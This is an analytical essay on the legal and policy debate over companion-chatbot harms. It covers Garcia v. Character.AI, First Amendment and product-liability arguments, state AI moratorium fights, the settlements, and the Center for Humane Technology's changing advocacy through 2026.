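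This seems right about Barrett's opinion, which is weak support for the conclusion Conway drew from it. But the point doesn't fully answer Garcia's argument, since a right to receive speech still requires that the thing received be speech. The free-speech group FIRE responded to that argument directly, saying that putting words together to convey messages and information is "the essence of speech", whatever tool a person uses to do it.

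On 23 June, FIRE filed its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), asking Conway to let an appeals court take up the question immediately. An amicus brief is an argument from someone outside the case. FIRE feared that an early ruling about a new technology could become the default for decades, and that uncertainty would discourage lawful expression in the meantime. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology also filed a brief together. According to EFF, Conway decided not to send the question to the appeals court at that point.

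### Would protecting the output make the chatbot a person?

In the April 2026 episode, Carlton also objected to the speech defence on the grounds that extending First Amendment protection to a chatbot would be "the beginning of what we call legal personhood". Legal personhood for AI means treating an AI system as having its own legal rights or duties, as corporations do. Carlton thought this would move the blame from the company to the chatbot, giving the company a "liability shield". A family would be suing a piece of software, and Carlton asked how anyone would collect damages from it or make it behave differently.

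Carlton knew that Character.AI had argued from listeners' rights, and described this as a "backdoor" route to legal personhood for the chatbot. But the argument does not lead to personhood. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights and, in a footnote to the same passage, denied that the chatbot was a person. Video games have had First Amendment protection since 2011 without being treated as legal persons. A company can also base a speech defence on the rights of its own staff, who are already people.

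In all these versions the company remains the defendant. If the defence succeeds, the family's claim fails, so Carlton is right that speech protection could shield a company from liability. It would protect the company as it protects a publisher, without shifting the blame to the chatbot.

Even legal personhood for a chatbot would not by itself shift liability away from the company. Employees are persons, and their employers are still liable for much of the harm they do at work. A legislature or court would need to add a rule releasing the company. Carlton's question about damages is a good argument against such a rule, because a chatbot owns nothing to pay them with, but Character.AI had not asked for one. Carlton also said that companies "have been pushing for" legal personhood, but the example given was this same motion, which does not support the claim.

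Carlton's worry makes more sense as a prediction. If courts protect text that has no human speaker, someone may later argue that the machine has rights in it. That would take several more steps, and at least one recent decision points the other way. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that when an AI agent gets into a computer system, a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under US hacking law. Mike Masnick, whose report appears on Techdirt's *negligence* page, thought the difficulty would be working out which person. That is a problem for victims, but a different one from having only a chatbot to sue.

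### Where the sides still disagree

AEI thinks the distinction between design and content is artificial, because the case "boils down to" whether a chatbot's words caused harm. Conway's reasoning is open to this criticism, since every sentence a chatbot writes is possible only because of how someone built it, and that test alone would turn all content into design. A more useful test may be whether the company could fix the fault without anyone deciding what a character may say. Age checks and a report button pass easily, but human mannerisms are harder to classify. Conway listed them under design, but "Uhm" and "I love you" are words, and a ban on declarations of love restricts content even if engineers carry it out by retraining the model. This is awkward for Carlton, whose argument depends more on anthropomorphic design than on age checks.

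Later defendants have disputed that product liability applies to chatbots. In May 2026 Google, facing a father's suit over his son's suicide, argued that chatbots' "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). That objection is weak where a plaintiff blames the chatbot's training or safeguards, which are the same for many users.

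OpenAI has a better argument in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Courts have long been reluctant to call information a product, and these suits have less to do with emotional attachment than Garcia's did. A widow suing over the shooting answers that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to protect its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

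Another suit against OpenAI, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, survived an early challenge in April 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the judge decided only that related cases in state court were no reason to stop the suit, so the decision does little to settle whether a chatbot's output is a product or speech.

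The sides also disagree about who, if anyone, is speaking. Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, told Bloomberg Government that a chatbot's output is "purely a process of statistical correlation" and that after rough initial settings "it's on its own". EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology argue that the output often reflects human expression because people shape it at every stage. Developers choose the training data, write the standing instructions, and have human raters reward some answers and mark down others, such as answers about whether the climate is changing. Users then add their own instructions.

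Both sides have trouble staying consistent. The plaintiffs argue under Section 230 that Character.AI created the text, and under the First Amendment that nobody expressed anything. These can both be true, since a company can produce text without meaning anything by it, but they are hard to reconcile with Carlton's claim that Character.AI deliberately trained its characters to sound loving. The more deliberate the training was, the more it looks like an author's choice. EFF's account creates the opposite problem for the companies. If their choices shape what the chatbot writes, they have a harder time blaming a bad reply on the user or on chance.

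The last disagreement is about what liability would do to lawful speech. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that without speech protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, would likewise rather treat AI output as speech than let the government decide what AI may produce. The law professor Eugene Volokh was more worried about juries. He observed that *Romeo and Juliet* romanticises teenage suicide, and did not want a jury deciding whether that was unreasonable.

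Juries pose a real danger, because a company that cannot predict a verdict will cut more than it has to. The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025) suggests that strict liability could bring better age checks and clearer warnings, or could lead some firms to withdraw such apps. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that early wins in this kind of litigation might give plaintiffs false hope, or that their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". An adult writing a novel about suicide with a chatbot's help would lose very little from age checks, but would lose something if companies banned the subject.

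Companies could still lose some cases if courts treated chatbot output as speech. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, pointed out that speech can also be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. EFF accepts that governments may regulate chatbots if the rules fit the harm. Carlton therefore doesn't need a court to rule that chatbot output is not speech. A claim about missing age checks could succeed without that ruling, which would also give governments a power over what chatbots tell adults that Garcia's case never required.

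## How the message changed as courts and legislatures acted

In late 2024 Carlton mostly talked about one company. By 2026 Carlton was talking about AI in general, with companion chatbots as one example among several. The lawsuits and the fight in Congress over state AI laws explain some of this change, but less of Carlton's growing interest in culture, which was already clear before the Garcia case ended.

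### One company, late 2024

In December 2024, Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, announced an investigation into Character.AI and 13 other technology companies. In a statement for the Center for Humane Technology, Carlton criticised only Character.AI by name, though she added that "no tech company" should profit from products that abuse children. Naming only Character.AI made sense at the time, since it was the company that families were suing.

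Carlton also said that CHT was "relieved to see state authorities stepping up". Paxton was enforcing two Texas laws, one on children's online safety and one on data privacy, neither specific to AI. Garcia also relied on ordinary liability and consumer law. This reliance on general laws became relevant five months later, when Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI.

### Wider targets in 2025

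On 1 May 2025, Axios published an article with Carlton about Meta's plans for chatbot friends. Meta was a much larger target than Character.AI because it could offer companions to people who had never looked for one.

Carlton turned next to Congress, where the House of Representatives had put a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI into its budget bill. Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that it would also have bound cities and counties. The Center for Humane Technology published a statement on the proposal, co-written by Carlton, on 16 May. Two days earlier, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2025) had objected that the moratorium would nullify state AI rules already in force.

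Conway let the Garcia case proceed on 21 May, and Carlton celebrated a "tidal shift" in the courts that week. The day after the ruling, the House passed the moratorium, which aimed to stop states from writing their own AI laws.

At the end of June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz proposed cutting the moratorium from ten years to five and exempting some laws, including those that protect children. The consumer group Public Citizen replied that the new text "fixes nothing" (Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025)). On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

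Supporters of a federal block on state AI laws tried again with the annual defence bill, and in December President Trump signed an executive order against such laws. CHT responded that states were "delivering those essential safeguards" and that the administration was giving in to the technology industry (Center for Humane Technology's *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption*). CHT issued the statement as an organisation, so the wording may not be Carlton's.

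OpenAI became a target in August, when the Raines sued the company. This widened the argument more than adding Meta had, because ChatGPT was not a companion app.

Lawmakers moved in a similar direction in September 2025, when Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in the Senate. The bill would define AI systems as products in federal law, which is close to the nationwide rules Carlton had wanted in November 2024. Furlong, not Carlton, made the case for it on CHT's podcast in April 2026. He liked that the bill had sponsors from both parties and that liability needs few detailed rules.

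In October California adopted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law addresses some of the gaps that Garcia's lawyers alleged in Character.AI, but companies can still build chatbots that profess love to adults.

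### Character.AI's limits on minors, and the settlements

Character.AI made its biggest change on 29 October, when it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and lower that limit over the following weeks. The company also introduced age checks and told Fortune that teenagers could still make videos and stories with characters.

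The age limit went far beyond the safeguards of December 2024 and was close to what Jain had asked for on the podcast. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen another company "take responsibility in this manner" (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). Character.AI cited questions from regulators. It had also faced a year of lawsuits and bad press, so there is no good reason to credit Carlton's interviews for the decision.

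Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 reported by CNN's Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, called the agreement one "in principle". The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

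Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that none of the court documents gave the settlement's terms, so we don't know how much the companies paid, if anything, or whether they promised any changes to the product. The families' lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center then issued a joint statement with Character.AI that praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety. Thirteen months earlier, Carlton had accused the company of "total disregard for user safety". Both sides of the settlement had reasons to be polite, so the statement is poor evidence that the product had become safe.

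Carlton does not seem to have commented publicly on the settlement when it was announced. Haley Hinkle, policy counsel at Fairplay, a group that campaigns on children's use of screens, welcomed "some small measure of justice" for the families but said that "we must not view this settlement as an ending" (Fairplay's *Statement on Google and Character.AI Settlement with Families* (2026)). Legal action against Character.AI continued the day after the filing, when Kentucky sued the company and became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026)). The Raines' suit against OpenAI was not part of the settlements.

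### From lawsuits to culture

Carlton turned to culture before the Garcia case was over. Puri's *RegulatingAI Podcast* released its interview with her on 18 December 2025, almost three weeks before the settlements. In Mukherjee's written account, her deepest concern was "cultural loss", the possibility that people who rely on chatbots for company will lose some of their capacity for relationships, empathy and critical thinking.

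Carlton said in that interview that the suicides and delusions described in lawsuits were early warnings, because a product that harms even a small percentage of its users will harm many people once enough use it. That is true, but the argument depends on someone knowing the percentage. Mukherjee also mentions that nearly half of high school students know someone who uses chatbots for emotional connection. This is a loose measure of use, because a whole class may know the same person.

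CHT published Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* in spring 2026, and Carlton and Furlong presented it on the podcast on 2 April. It has seven principles:

1. AI should be built safely and transparently.
2. AI companies owe a duty of care to the public.
3. AI design should center human well-being.
4. AI should not automate away meaningful work and human dignity.
5. AI innovation should not come at the expense of rights and freedom.
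6. AI should have internationally agreed limits.
7. Power over AI should be balanced in society.

CHT proposes changes to norms, laws and product design under each principle. The lawsuits had mostly concerned the second and third. The others extend to layoffs, surveillance, military competition and the political influence of AI companies. Carlton defended this breadth by saying that AI affects so many parts of life that people have to reconsider all of them at once. This breadth also makes the proposals harder to test. A court can decide whether an app without age checks is defective, but what would count as successfully protecting meaningful work is much less clear.

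Carlton's demands of companies also changed. In the December interview, Carlton proposed a duty of care and product liability, which would let a company build what it liked but hold it responsible for any foreseeable harm. By April, Carlton also wanted companies to show that products were safe before selling them, with independent oversight because "AI companies can't grade their own homework". Liability mostly takes effect after someone has been hurt. Testing before release may prevent the injury, but it gives an outsider some say over what a company can sell.

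Near the end of the April episode, the host Josh Lash asked what listeners could do. Carlton answered that "culture is upstream from politics", because changed norms alter how people design products. Furlong had instead said that norms, laws and design reinforce one another. His account fits these cases better, because Character.AI let teenagers talk freely to its chatbots until families had sued and regulators had asked questions, and public attitudes to AI companions had hardly settled by then.

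Carlton cited the response to social media as evidence. Parents marched on Washington, and people turned their phone screens grey to make them less tempting. These actions may have helped, but many of the signs of progress Harris listed in the same episode were legal, such as age limits in Australia and a "big tobacco trial for social media". Two of the four defendants settled before that trial began in January 2026, Snap the week before and TikTok just before the start, leaving Meta and YouTube (Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial Over Youth Addiction* (2026)). Culture and law clearly affect each other here, and it is hard to tell which came first.

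Carlton gave a talk, "The Future of Human Meaning", on 14 May 2026 at TEDxMiami, a locally organised event licensed by TED, although CHT's biography calls it a TED Talk. Soul of Miami's *TEDxMiami* listed Carlton's subject as the future of relationships. According to Recall's *The Future of Human Meaning* (2026), an automated summary of the recording, Carlton also discussed AI's effects on thinking, identity and work, and compared the present to the unsettled period after the printing press. In that summary, Carlton advised deciding which human values need protection, seeking legal rights to protect them, and agreeing on norms for using AI. Companion chatbots were still one of the most urgent examples, but they were no longer the main subject.

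### What stayed the same

CHT's central legal claims, that AI is a product and that companies are responsible for its harms, had hardly changed by April 2026. But it now presented both as norms for the public to adopt, and Carlton called them "direct counters" to what technology companies had been saying for decades. By then, Furlong was doing most of the explaining.

Carlton also kept and expanded her comparison with social media. She still spoke of a "race to intimacy" in April 2026, and a few months earlier had told Puri that AI was amplifying social media's mistakes because a chatbot is always available and responds to its user's emotions. The comparison helps explain why a company might want users to become attached, but it is less useful for predicting how much harm will follow, since a feed of other people's posts and a private conversation with a machine may affect people quite differently.

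### Would regulation stifle innovation?

Carlton answered this objection by arguing that liability leaves engineers free. Car makers can design whatever they like, but they pay if a foreseeable defect injures someone. This answers the charge that regulators will dictate how chatbots work well, but it answers less well the worry that a small company cannot predict what a jury will call a defect. It also does not cover the independent testing that Carlton later supported, so a start-up might reasonably accept liability but object to the testing.

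Carlton told Puri that many of the benefits people hope for, such as early detection of disease, climate modelling and business efficiency, do not need huge general-purpose models. This is a reply to some defenders of fast development, who say that today's harms are necessary for later breakthroughs. Disease detection is a fair example, because a model trained only on scans can do much of it, but business efficiency is a poor one, because many businesses use general-purpose models. Carlton did not really need this argument, since a company can pursue a cure for cancer without letting a 14-year-old have a romance with its chatbot.

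### Would it lose the race with China?

In the April 2026 episode, host Sasha Fegan raised the argument that state regulation would weaken American AI companies against China. Carlton replied that "the majority of legislation being introduced at the state level" concerned "things like AI chatbots", and asked how a chatbot was helping in the race with China.

Carlton gave no count, and the claim is hard to check because "things like" could cover almost any consumer product. It is doubtful if it means chatbots alone, because speakers in the same episode also mentioned state bills or laws on sexual deepfakes, legal personhood, safety testing and whistleblowers. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* also describes a variety of bills on how companies design and use AI. NCSL's figure of at least 45 states active on AI does not sort their bills by subject.

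One law that slowed the training of the most advanced models could affect competition with China more than a hundred laws on companion apps, so counting the laws would not settle the question. Anyone worried about China would look first at laws like California's SB 53, which requires AI companies to publish their safety and risk practices.

Another answer to Carlton's question follows from Carlton's own argument. If intimate conversations supply data that improves a company's models, as Carlton said earlier in the same episode, then chatbots do contribute something to the race, though the contribution from lonely teenagers is probably small and most people would not want to win that way. Carlton cannot easily claim both that these conversations make AI much more powerful and that they are irrelevant to who has the most powerful AI.

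The reply is effective against the original moratorium, which would have blocked rules on companion apps to protect research that had little to do with them. It is less effective against the June 2025 version, which nominally exempted laws protecting children.

### One federal standard or fifty?

Fegan also asked whether state laws would produce an unenforceable patchwork. Carlton said that companies had "weaponized" this idea to push for the moratorium, and that the moratorium would have stopped the states while Congress had no plan of its own. The lack of a federal plan is a strong objection to the moratorium. The companies' motives don't show that the patchwork argument is wrong, since companies can have selfish reasons for saying something true.

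Furlong said the country needs both state and federal laws, because states can act quickly and know their residents, while federal law can protect everyone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America had another reason not to wait for Washington, since they had been asking Congress for a comprehensive privacy law for more than 25 years without getting one (Tech Policy Press' *Debunking myths about AI laws and the proposed moratorium*).

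Even so, there is a serious case for a single standard. A company cannot easily make its chatbot behave differently in Ohio than in California. If it follows the strictest state's rules everywhere, that state's legislature decides for people who never voted for it. Puri's notes on an interview with Scott Wiener, the California senator behind SB 53, present California's power to shape national standards as an advantage, but a voter elsewhere may disagree. Large companies can also afford lawyers for fifty sets of rules more easily than the start-ups that might compete with them. And children in a state that passes no law are not protected by the laws of other states.

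The main danger is that Congress would replace strong state laws with a weak national one. Kak and Myers West warned in *The storm clouds looming past the state moratorium*, after the 2025 fight, that weak regulation could be as bad as none. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid this but leave companies with much of the patchwork of state laws they complain about.

Carlton and Furlong both used cars as a comparison, and the way the US regulates cars suggests a compromise. The federal government sets safety standards, and states generally cannot impose different ones on the same point, but an injured driver can often still sue the manufacturer. A similar law for chatbots would take some power from the states that acted first, but it could give families in every state the clear liability rules Carlton asked for in November 2024.
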